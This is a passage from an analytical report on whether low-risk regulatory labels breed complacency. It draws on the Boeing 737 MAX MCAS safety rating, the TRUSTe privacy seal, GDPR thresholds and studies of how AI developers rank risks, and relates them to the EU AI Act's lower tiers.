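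Some of the overconfidence came from experience rather than a label. Nuclear plants had run for years with no evidence of harm to the public, and the Kemeny Commission thought that a belief in their safety "grew into a conviction" among the people responsible for them. An AI company whose product has drawn no complaints could become complacent in the same way, whatever the product's legal tier.

### How Boeing rated the 737 MAX's trim system

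Aircraft makers classify failures into four main categories of severity: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. They must show that the more severe a failure would be, the less likely it is. A catastrophic failure, which would normally destroy the aircraft, must be extremely improbable. The rating also affects the design, because US guidance says no single broken part should be able to cause a catastrophe.

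The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the plane's nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

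On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar fault. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

Boeing had assessed the risk of MCAS activating when it shouldn't and rated this failure "major" in normal flight, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The rating meant that the failure might make the plane harder to control or give the crew more work, and that its probability was remote.

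For more extreme manoeuvres Boeing rated the failure "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than one in ten million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, explains how Boeing met that requirement. It assumed that a plane would be in such a manoeuvre only one-thousandth of the time. If $p$ is the probability that MCAS fails, the requirement becomes

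$$p \times 10^{-3} \le 10^{-7}, \quad \text{so} \quad p \le 10^{-4}$$

The acceptable failure rate for MCAS itself was therefore as high as one in 10,000. The review team objected that the one-thousandth figure came from guidance on choosing test flights, and that Boeing should not have used it to show that a system was reliable enough.

### Four seconds

The "major" rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly notice and correct the unwanted movement, and would follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabilizer if it continued. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a problem and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat these four seconds as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond.

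MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second. In four seconds it would move by

$$0.27 \times 4 = 1.08 \text{ degrees}$$

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without difficulty.

The review team found no studies to support the four seconds assumed in the guidance. Test pilots, unlike airline pilots on an ordinary flight, know which fault is coming and how to respond. The three-second reaction time goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event.

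Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but it did not simulate the broken sensor that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the bad sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first.

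| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots respond in about four seconds | One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten |
| Stabilizer movement alone is a fair test of the fault | The sensor fault also set off several unrelated alerts |
| Repeated activations are no worse than one, because pilots correct each one fully | The Lion Air crew did not fully correct the last few |

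The assumption had some basis. On the Lion Air plane's flight before the crash, with the same faulty sensor, the crew switched off the automatic trim and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

### The safety assessment after the redesign

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked how the plane handled near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It also increased the maximum distance MCAS could move the stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

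The increase made the pilots' reaction time matter more. At 0.27 degrees a second, the original version would have reached its limit in about two seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to react would have faced no more movement than one who took four. The stronger version needed about nine seconds to reach its limit, so the slower pilot could face more than twice as much movement from a single activation.

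Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it did not update its formal safety assessment when it extended the software to low speeds. The assessment covered the software requirements only up to revision C, but the FAA certified the plane with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after revision C.

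But Boeing did review the rating. The NTSB notes that after the 2016 change, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator and left the classification as it was. The fault lay partly in the scope of that review, because a new simulator session could not reveal the effect of a broken sensor if nobody simulated one.

The same problem affected Boeing's analysis of combined failures. For the sensors that fed MCAS, Boeing examined only what it thought was the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. That case was already catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. As at Three Mile Island, the focus on the worst case left a simpler failure unexamined. Boeing never analysed a false reading from one sensor alone, which is what occurred in both crashes.

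The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs that Boeing's hazard assessments documented a design its engineers had already chosen, although the assessments should have helped shape it. Some engineers described their work as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily understanding the safety reasons behind them. The Kemeny Commission had made a similar complaint about compliance in the nuclear industry 40 years earlier.

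An Article 6(3) assessment could go out of date in the same way. Suppose the CV company writes its exemption for a converter that only reformats CVs, and a later version also fills in missing dates. The team might reread the old assessment and confirm each conclusion without asking what the new feature could get wrong.

### Cost pressure and concealment

On another reading, Boeing wanted cheap, quick certification and described MCAS in whatever way would achieve it, and the rating did not make the company careless. This view comes mainly from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, based on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

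Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to avoid expensive pilot training. In 2013, a group of its employees discussed the risk that emphasising MCAS as a new function would have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing recorded the problem in its tracking database as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and to keep using the name MCAS internally.

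The committee's staff also found that Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption from the start. In a 2012 simulator session, one test pilot dealt with the fault in about four seconds with a colleague's help, but another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the rating to catastrophic, since some pilots might not react in time. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the ten-second result, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about it.

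Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, naming it and describing it as new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing did not hide the system's existence from regulators, but say Boeing played down its importance. In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger version, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The committee found no evidence on whether he knew about the redesign.

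The documents are strong evidence that cost influenced how Boeing described MCAS, but weaker evidence that cost determined the hazard rating. The 2013 discussion was about names, certification work and training, and it did not include senior managers. Boeing's engineers also had a sincere reason to consider MCAS familiar, since a version of it already flew on a military tanker. However, the tanker's version used at least two sensors, could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

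Cost pressure and complacency can also affect different people. Those who planned in 2013 how to present MCAS knew what they were avoiding, but others may have trusted what they were told. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

Some engineers stayed vigilant despite the rating. In December 2015, one asked, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures", meaning the sensors that measure the plane's angle to the airflow. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS kept working against the pilot, engineers again asked about faulty sensors. A colleague replied to one query, "I don't think it is safety", while acknowledging that a pilot could end up with the stabilizer far out of position. Participants in a meeting then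 concluded that other systems would react to a sensor fault, that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison, and that no redesign was needed.

This resembles Bhaskar's experiment, in which students who faced inspections put nearly as much effort into the lower-risk asset as other students did but seemed to ignore more of the warnings about it. People at Boeing also looked for the problem and found it, but then decided it did not matter. The emails do not show that the "major" rating led to that decision, but a team that already believes a fault is manageable has less reason to reopen the design.

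The FAA also paid less attention to MCAS. It first kept approval of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in that part of Boeing, and the FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The office therefore had to concentrate on what seemed new or dangerous, and Boeing had presented MCAS as neither. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency, but no breach of the rules.

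The 737 MAX case suggests two risks in letting AI companies help choose their own regulatory labels. A regulator that trusts such a label may fail to scrutinize the products whose makers had the most to gain from it. The company's own staff may also come to believe a description that their colleagues wrote to save money.

### Baby sleepers outside the bassinet standard

In 2009, Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play Sleeper, which held a baby at an angle of about 30 degrees. The US standard for bassinets covers beds with a slope of no more than 10 degrees, so it did not apply to the sleeper. An industry standards body later wrote a separate standard for inclined sleepers. In April 2019, Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million Rock 'n Play Sleepers after reports of more than 30 infant deaths.

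The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted a rule in 2021 that extended the bassinet requirements to infant sleep products with no mandatory standard of their own. Congress banned sleepers with a slope of more than 10 degrees in 2022.

The sleeper fell outside the stricter standard because its slope made it a different kind of product from the one the standard described. Nobody had found that inclined sleepers were safer than bassinets, and the slope was itself a hazard. Similarly, a system can fall into the AI Act's residual class merely because nobody put its use on a list.

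The sleeper is still a weak example of a label reducing vigilance. Fisher-Price designed and launched it years before the separate standard existed, so that standard cannot explain the original design. The case mainly shows how a hazardous product can stay on the market when a duty is missing.

### Why accidents cannot settle the question

Investigators study equipment that failed. Engineers left many other parts off the "safety-related" list and rated many other aircraft faults as "major", but parts that never failed don't prompt inquiries. If most of these lenient classifications were right, they saved a great deal of effort and did little harm.

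Even a thorough investigation may not separate the effect of a label from the effect of the duties it removes, because either could leave few checks on the failed part. More specific evidence, such as an email in which an engineer dismisses a warning because of a part's class, can help distinguish them. The investigations of both accidents produced many documents but little evidence of that kind.

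The numbers are also hard to judge without a comparison. For the nine stuck relief valves, that would be how often such valves opened and closed properly, or how often "safety-related" valves stuck. In aviation, the overall record suggests that the classifications usually work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. That record also reflects good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, so it does not prove that the lenient ratings were accurate. But such a low crash rate would be hard to explain if engineers regularly neglected everything below the top category.

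Accidents are more useful for showing how a classification can fail than how often it does. At Three Mile Island, two parts each escaped checks because of the other. At Boeing, a system became stronger but kept the same rating. Measuring how often such failures happen requires data on many companies, including those where nothing went wrong.

### What happens to certified workplaces on average

Workplace safety certificates provide such data. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing risks to workers. To be certified, a workplace had to set up a system for finding and controlling hazards and have outside auditors check it. If certificates generally make managers complacent, injuries should rise after certification, or at least fall less than in similar workplaces without it.

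Safer workplaces may find it easier to get a certificate, so simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces could make certification look more effective than it is. Researchers can reduce this selection bias by comparing the change in safety over time at each certified workplace with the change at similar uncertified ones. Random assignment would remove the bias, and regulators have sometimes used it for workplace inspections, but companies choose whether to seek a certificate.

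Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel studied OHSAS 18001 using injury records from American workplaces. They found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to become certified, and that injuries fell after certification compared with similar workplaces. Widespread complacency would produce the opposite result. The comparison cannot rule out every other cause, such as a new manager who both sought the certificate and improved safety.

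An average improvement can also include workplaces that got worse. Suppose 100 plants each had ten injuries a year before certification. Afterward, 70 of them take the standard seriously and cut their injuries to seven each, while the other 30 become less careful and their injuries rise to 11 each. The total falls from 1,000 to 820, an 18% improvement, even though 30 plants became more dangerous.

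Research on ISO 14001, a standard for managing a company's effects on the environment, suggests that such differences matter. Aravind and Christmann compared certified facilities that kept to the standard after certification with those that followed it only loosely. The first group had better environmental performance. The second group's compliance was symbolic, since they held the certificate without fully adopting the practices behind it. Their weaker results do not show that the certificate made them complacent, because they may never have intended to change.

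These averages are evidence against the idea that certificates usually make companies less careful. They are weaker evidence about low-risk labels for AI. A workplace safety certificate requires managers to look for hazards, so it can improve safety even if it also makes some of them overconfident. A developer in the AI Act's residual class gets the reassurance without being required to look for hazards. Injury records also measure a harm everyone already knows about, so they cannot show whether certified companies became slower to notice harms the standard did not cover.

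## Data protection: privacy seals, exemptions and high-risk thresholds

American workplaces with few injuries were more likely than others to get a safety certificate. With privacy seals, however, worse websites can be more likely to get one. In the 2000s, websites with the best-known seal were worse on average than those without it.

EU data protection law also has two features that resemble the AI Act's lower tiers: a duty that begins only when the risk is high, and an exemption that organisations apply to themselves. Researchers have studied companies' responses to privacy law in more depth than their responses to most other kinds of regulation, but they disagree about the results.

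### Websites with the TRUSTe seal

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested the seal issued by TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of websites' privacy practices. He compared TRUSTe's membership list with ratings of about half a million of the most popular websites from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites automatically, gave a different email address to every sign-up form it found, and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed every program the sites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

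Edelman made the same comparison for the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a rival certifier.

| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Rate with the seal | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A site with the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. One site with the seal, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and a test address given to it received 485 emails a week. The gap remained after Edelman controlled for popularity and commercial status, and also when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

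A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. If $s$ means that a site has the seal and $t$ that it is trustworthy, the condition is

$$P(s \mid t) > P(s \mid \text{not } t)$$

By Edelman's counts, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, so a well-informed shopper who saw the seal should have trusted the site less.

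Edelman blames adverse selection, in which sites that don't deserve a seal are disproportionately likely to seek one. A dishonest site has a lot to gain from looking honest, and TRUSTe made that easy by relying mainly on applicants' own descriptions of their practices. TRUSTe earned a fee for each seal it granted and had revoked only two in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

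BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and seems to have avoided the problem, although three bad sites are too few to be sure. Its checks were slow, it issued only 631 seals, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. Edelman disclosed that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, the source of his ratings.

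A more serious difficulty is that TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor judged different things. TRUSTe's rules did not limit the number of emails a site could send or the spyware in its downloads, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, argues that most users would agree with SiteAdvisor about such a site. He is probably right, but then the result shows that TRUSTe's rules missed much of what users cared about more than it shows that members broke them.

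### What the seal study shows about complacency

Edelman's main comparison is a snapshot, so it can't show whether any site became less careful after getting the seal. Suppose a share $q$ of members were already untrustworthy when they joined, and a share $d$ of the rest went bad later. The share of bad sites in the snapshot is

$$q + (1-q)d$$

The snapshot can't show whether good members later declined. If members started out no worse than other sites, with $q$ at 2.5%, a later decline in 3.0% of the good ones would produce the observed 5.4%, but so would a starting $q$ of 5.4% with no decline.

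Edelman's historical data support the selection explanation. He found TRUSTe's old membership lists in an internet archive and applied each site's current rating to every year. None of the 61 members in July 1998 was untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Because each site's rating stays fixed, the rise can come only from changes in who belonged to the programme.

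If having a seal slowly made sites careless, the earliest members should have looked worst when SiteAdvisor tested them, but they looked best. This is only slight evidence against complacency, because some early members may have given up the seal, and at the 2006 rate, a group of 61 sites would contain no bad ones about 12% of the time by chance. TRUSTe's founding members were also trustworthy companies that hoped to prevent government regulation, so they may have been less likely than most to become careless.

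Annual rechecks could help a certification scheme catch sites whose standards had slipped. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, settled a case against TRUSTe over rechecks it had promised but not made. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe missed more than 1,000 rechecks between 2006 and January 2013, and that it let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it had become a for-profit company. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process, and the FTC approved the final order in March 2015.

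TRUSTe probably did most of its rechecks. If it had about 1,500 members throughout those seven years, it should have done more than 10,000. The FTC did not allege that the skipped members' privacy practices had worsened, so the case is evidence about TRUSTe's vigilance, not its members'. Comparing skipped members with rechecked ones would come much closer to testing whether members became complacent, provided TRUSTe had not skipped the members it already trusted.

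In 1999 the FTC had itself endorsed private certifiers, including TRUSTe, as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. For years afterwards, both users and officials trusted privacy seals that depended largely on what companies wrote about their own websites.

### The GDPR's two thresholds

The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, but some of its duties apply only above a threshold. Article 35 requires the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, to carry out an impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. For recruitment software, the controller is usually the employer that uses it, not the company that built it.

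Article 35 names three uses that always need an assessment:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them
- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

National authorities publish lists of further uses that require an assessment. An employer that lets a CV ranker decide whom to interview would almost certainly need one, while an employer that only uses software to convert CVs to another format would have to judge for itself whether the risk is high.

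An organisation that decides the risk is not high need not notify anyone. The AI Act is stricter, since a provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption must register the system. A data protection authority may learn that an employer skipped an assessment only when a complaint or leak prompts an investigation, so wrong decisions are hard to count. They are also easy to forget, because an organisation that screened itself out has no assessment to revisit in the review required when the risk changes.

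The other threshold concerns record-keeping. Article 30 requires organisations to keep a record of what personal data they use, why, and who receives it. Article 30(5) exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees, unless the use is likely to pose a risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive data or criminal records. Even a company with ten employees must therefore record its use of personal data for a monthly payroll, because that use is more than occasional.

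There is better evidence on how advisers interpret these rules than on how often companies wrongly escape them. For *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives of compliance vendors, and studied the industry's seminars, guidebooks and product demonstrations. Waldman found that much of the professional advice treated "risk" in the GDPR as risk to the company, although the term mainly refers to risk to the people whose data an organisation uses. One journal article on the GDPR's risk-based approach was mostly about how impact assessments could reduce a company's exposure to penalties. TrustArc, called TRUSTe until 2017, co-published a study that ranked parts of the GDPR by how dangerous it would be for a company to break them.

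This change of meaning could shift the threshold without anyone lying. The employer with the converter might think that a regulator is unlikely to fine it, conclude that the risk is low, and skip the assessment, even though a leak would expose thousands of applicants. Waldman's evidence shows how a company might come to decide that it doesn't need an assessment, but he did not count how many organisations had skipped one that was required.

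### Proposals to widen the exemptions

The records exemption may soon cover far more companies. *EU Votes GDPR Records Exemption for Firms Under 1,000 Staff* (Touil, 2026) reports that the European Parliament voted in late November 2026 to exempt firms with fewer than 1,000 employees unless their use of data is high-risk. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) also reports that obligations remain for high-risk activities, and says the change is part of a simplification package called Omnibus IV.

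The new rule would raise the size limit and change the risk test. A company with 600 employees currently has to keep records of how it uses data, whatever the risk. After the change, it would have to keep them only if it judged some of those uses to be high-risk. It might have to make that judgement without any such records, and could miss a risky use because nobody had written it down.

A broader set of GDPR amendments in the Digital Omnibus is less advanced, and is separate from the AI amendments that took effect in July. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Council would keep the current definition of personal data (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise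 privacy concerns*, 2026). A narrower definition would have worked like a very large exemption, because the GDPR applies only to personal data.

If the records exemption becomes law, researchers could compare how quickly companies with 950 and 1,050 employees discover leaks and answer complaints. The two groups should be similar in most ways, though some companies might hold down their headcount to stay exempt. Only the larger companies would have to keep full records whatever the risk. Any difference would mostly reflect the loss of that duty. Complacency about the product should play little part, because having 950 employees is no reason to think a company's data is safe.

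### Privacy officers under broad and detailed rules

The main evidence that uncertainty sustains vigilance comes from interviews with privacy officers, the managers responsible for privacy inside companies. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) draws on more than 60 interviews conducted in North America and Europe between 2008 and 2012. To choose interviewees, Bamberger and Mulligan asked regulators, lawyers, academics, campaigners and journalists which officers were leaders in the field. They also read internal documents and spoke to managers and engineers. The project later grew to almost 100 interviews in five countries (Mulligan and Bamberger, *The Modern Privacy Function*).

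American privacy law was patchy, and the FTC enforced a broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices but had no detailed privacy rules. The American officers said specific statutes had only limited influence on their work. They tried to anticipate what customers would expect and what would feel like a betrayal. One officer's bosses asked for a "wonderful privacy program" and added, "you tell us what that means".

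This vagueness gave the officers power, because nobody else in the company knew what the law would require next. Many of the officers were senior managers. They spent about half their time with people outside the company, such as regulators, campaigners and other privacy officers. Some companies also put staff with privacy training in their business units to catch problems during product design.

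German law was more comprehensive and detailed, but it still needed interpretation, and the regulators mostly gave advice. The law also required companies above a certain size to appoint an independent data protection officer, and these officers described working in much the same way as the Americans. French companies faced detailed registration requirements, and the Spanish regulator publicly punished breaches of formal rules. Companies in both countries tended to let the regulator define privacy and to concentrate on meeting its requirements.

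Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2024), a reissue of their 2015 book, concludes that corporate privacy practices were strongest in the countries with more ambiguous rules. The likely reason is that companies can end up following detailed rules instead of pursuing the goal behind them. When the rules are incomplete, a company has to use its own knowledge of its products, and it can consider harms that the rules never mention. For example, a device might constantly send data that reveals where its owner is or what medical treatment she needs. Even if the company had told her about this and obeyed every applicable law, a privacy officer who thinks about customers' expectations would still see a problem.

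Spain's regulator was active too, so an active regulator does not seem to be enough if it mainly punishes missing forms. Regulators in the United States and Germany also discussed new problems with companies and expected them to keep up.

Bamberger and Mulligan chose leading privacy officers, mostly at large companies, and say that the officers' answers do not describe companies in general. The officers also have a reason to make their own work sound important. The study measured staff, authority and procedures, not whether customers suffered fewer privacy harms.

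The countries differed in more than their rules. Germany, for example, had a stronger tradition of self-regulation than France. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the change in American companies to the FTC, but also to privacy advocates, the media, market pressure and the growth of the privacy profession. Any of these other factors could have made privacy officers more attentive without vague law.

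The interviews apply only indirectly to low-risk labels, because the officers knew they had duties but were unsure what those duties required. A provider in the AI Act's residual class knows that it has almost none. If uncertainty kept the officers looking outward, such a provider has less reason to do so. This remains a prediction, because Bamberger and Mulligan did not compare companies before and after they received a low-risk status.

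### When vague duties produce paperwork

Because privacy officers don't design products, Waldman (2018) spent 16 months interviewing nearly 80 technologists for *Designing Without Privacy*, along with 14 lawyers at private firms. Many technologists at high-tech companies thought privacy meant notifying users or encrypting data. Few engineers remembered meeting a lawyer or privacy officer one-on-one to discuss privacy in their work.

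Waldman argues that the engineers' narrower idea of privacy ends up in the product. The first version of Pokémon Go, for instance, gained full access to the Google accounts of players who signed in through Google. The developers called these permissions "erroneous".

He acknowledges that his interviewees were no more representative than Bamberger and Mulligan's. About a third were referred by other interviewees, and he approached some of the rest at technology conferences. He also found some support for the earlier study's emphasis on regulators, since companies that had faced strong regulatory action were better at building privacy into their designs.

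In his 2020 article, Waldman challenges the idea that vague law is good for vigilance. He adapts a theory that the legal scholar Lauren Edelman developed from American workplace discrimination law. In her account, lawmakers leave a term such as "discrimination" undefined, and companies' lawyers and compliance staff decide what it means in practice. These staff aim to protect the employer from lawsuits, so they create policies, training and complaint procedures. Judges then start to treat these as evidence that the company obeyed the law, and compliance becomes symbolic.

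Waldman sees the same process in privacy law. The FTC required companies to give users "adequate" notice without defining the word. It brought only about ten privacy cases a year, which left companies a lot of time to settle on convenient interpretations. The GDPR requires companies to build privacy into product design but is unclear about how. An impact assessment can then become what Waldman calls a "convenient paper trail", even if nobody changes the product.

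In both accounts, vague law gives power to a company's own professionals. The officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied used that power to look for new problems, whereas many of the professionals Waldman describes used it to protect their employers. Both accounts could be right about different companies, because Bamberger and Mulligan sought out the leaders, while Waldman looked at the wider compliance industry and the engineers. Waldman also acknowledges that many privacy professionals work hard for consumers.

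Waldman's view of detailed rules is closer to Bamberger and Mulligan's than it first appears. He thinks vague rules do the most damage when a company can also escape liability by producing documents, and Bamberger and Mulligan likewise found that French and Spanish companies relied on formalities as proof of compliance. A broad duty probably sustains vigilance only if somebody outside the company is likely to check more than the paperwork. Neither study tests this directly, because neither measured harm to users under different combinations of rules and enforcement.

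### What carries over to AI tiers

The lesson from TRUSTe applies most directly to voluntary certificates for AI. If a certifier earns a fee from each developer and relies on what developers write about their own systems, careless developers may be the most eager to apply. Buyers would then have reason to distrust the certificate even if it never made anyone less careful. Developers pay no certifier under Article 6(3), but it gives them a similar opportunity because nobody has to approve their reasoning before launch. This kind of selection is less likely when systems fall into the residual class by default, because developers don't apply for it.

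The GDPR's thresholds also closely resemble the AI Act's. Under both laws, an organisation decides for itself whether the stricter duties apply, saves money if it decides they don't, and might not reconsider when its product changes. But the GDPR keeps more protections in place below its thresholds. An employer that needs no impact assessment must still keep personal data secure, collect no more than it needs, and answer to a regulator that can fine it. The AI Act sets no comparable minimum for systems in its residual class.

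The privacy officers may be the hardest part to reproduce. Bamberger and Mulligan note that the chief privacy officer's job did not exist in American companies a decade before their research, and that the officers' influence grew as companies faced outside pressure and privacy professionals shared their methods. The GDPR requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, but the AI Act creates no equivalent post. A large company might give the work to its existing privacy team, while a small one may have nobody responsible for looking for other risks.

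A privacy officer's training would also cover only some of the possible harms. If the CV company had a privacy officer, she would probably ask whether the converter could leak applicants' addresses, but she would have less reason to ask whether a blind recruiter's screen reader could read the converted CVs.

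## What AI developers do when a system falls in a light tier

No known study isolates the effect of a legal risk tier on AI developers. The closest experiment is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which players choose between safe and unsafe ways of developing a technology. It varies how much private risk players face, but not what an official tells them about that risk.

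The other evidence is less direct. Researchers have interviewed developers, read what they write about their models, and asked people to classify systems under the AI Act. Journalists have described how one large company sorts its products by risk.

### How 35 developers ranked risks

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All of them built AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out several steps on a user's behalf. Before the interview, each developer picked the three principles, such as privacy or fairness, that worried them most for their product, and rated how relevant various related risks were. The researchers randomly chose five of the risks the developer had rated as relevant, and the developer ranked them and explained the order.

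Developers could give several reasons for ranking a risk highly.

| Why the risk mattered | Developers |
|---|---|
| The agent would do its task badly | 14 |
| Users would distrust the agent or find it hard to use | 13 |
| Failures in real use would be severe | 12 |
| Breaking a rule could have legal or financial consequences | 11 |
| Clients cared about it, or it affected current business goals | 9 |

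Most of these reasons concern the product's success. The developers paid less attention to wider effects such as job losses. Fourteen worried that an agent might leak company secrets or personal data, but Lee and colleagues still list privacy among the harms that developers did not treat as central.

The 11 developers who judged severity by the consequences of non-compliance are the most relevant to risk tiers. They considered some risks partly because of laws such as the GDPR and the AI Act. They may therefore never consider a risk that no law mentions, and may stop considering one when a product moves to a tier without legal duties. This is a reasonable guess, but Lee and colleagues did not test it, because they did not compare products with and without such duties.

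Even if the guess is right, it is mainly about duties. A rule that makes developers look harder raises their vigilance in the high-risk tier ($V_H$) above their vigilance when no law classifies the system ($V_0$). That doesn't mean a low-risk label would push their vigilance below $V_0$.

Some of the developers' other answers were closer to complacency. Fourteen considered how robust their system was and tended to rank a risk lower if they trusted the parts involved. One worried less about a type of hallucination because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". A low-risk label might reassure a team in the same way, although this developer was relying on experience with the team's own agents, and a legal tier contains much less information about a particular product.

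A low-risk label can't reassure engineers who leave legal questions to someone else. Fifteen developers said they had limited ownership of some risks, often because another team had built the component. One called himself "the tech guy" and said regulatory issues were "not really my concern". If many engineers think like this, a product's legal tier will affect their testing only when a manager changes their instructions or budget.

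The interviews also suggest that legal duties matter most for faults that hurt people other than the system's users. The CV company has a business reason to fix faults that recruiters notice, whatever the converter's tier. Without a legal duty, it has little reason to look for faults that mostly hurt applicants, such as misread diplomas, and looking is expensive. Twenty-two of the 35 developers said that reducing risks added to engineering costs, and nine had put off this work because of time pressure.

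These developers were probably more careful than most, because Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on the risks of agents, at a company with its own AI ethics board. The ranking task covered only risks that a developer had rated as relevant, so it could not reveal harms that nobody on the team had thought of.

### The risks that model cards leave out

Documents offer a broader view than interviews with one company's staff. Developers who share AI models on the website Hugging Face often publish a model card, which describes what the model does and where it may fail. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 for *The AI Model Risk Catalog*.

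Only 9,668 cards, or about 2% of the total, named any risks. Of the 64,116 cards that had a section on risks or limitations, 52,983 still contained the default template asking the developer to fill it in. The cards that named risks contained 37,401 mentions of them, including duplicates.

Rao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract these mentions and sort them into seven categories. They ran each classification three times and kept a category if it came up in at least two runs. On a sample of 50 risks, the categories matched human labels 84% of the time. They then sorted 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI, into the same categories.

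| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 2% |

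The largest shortfall is in malicious use, such as fraud. Malicious use makes up more than five times as large a share of incidents as of developers' mentions. Developers seem to write mostly about errors their model might make, and much less about how people might misuse it.

Malicious use also makes up only 4% of the risks when each distinct risk counts once, so the low share isn't just a result of cards repeating each other's text. Bias in the incident data is harder to rule out. Journalists are more likely to report a scam that uses a fake video than a model that handles long texts badly, so malicious use may be a smaller share of all harm than of recorded harm. The comparison also matches categories rather than individual models, so it can't show whether the developers of the models that scammers used had warned about scams.

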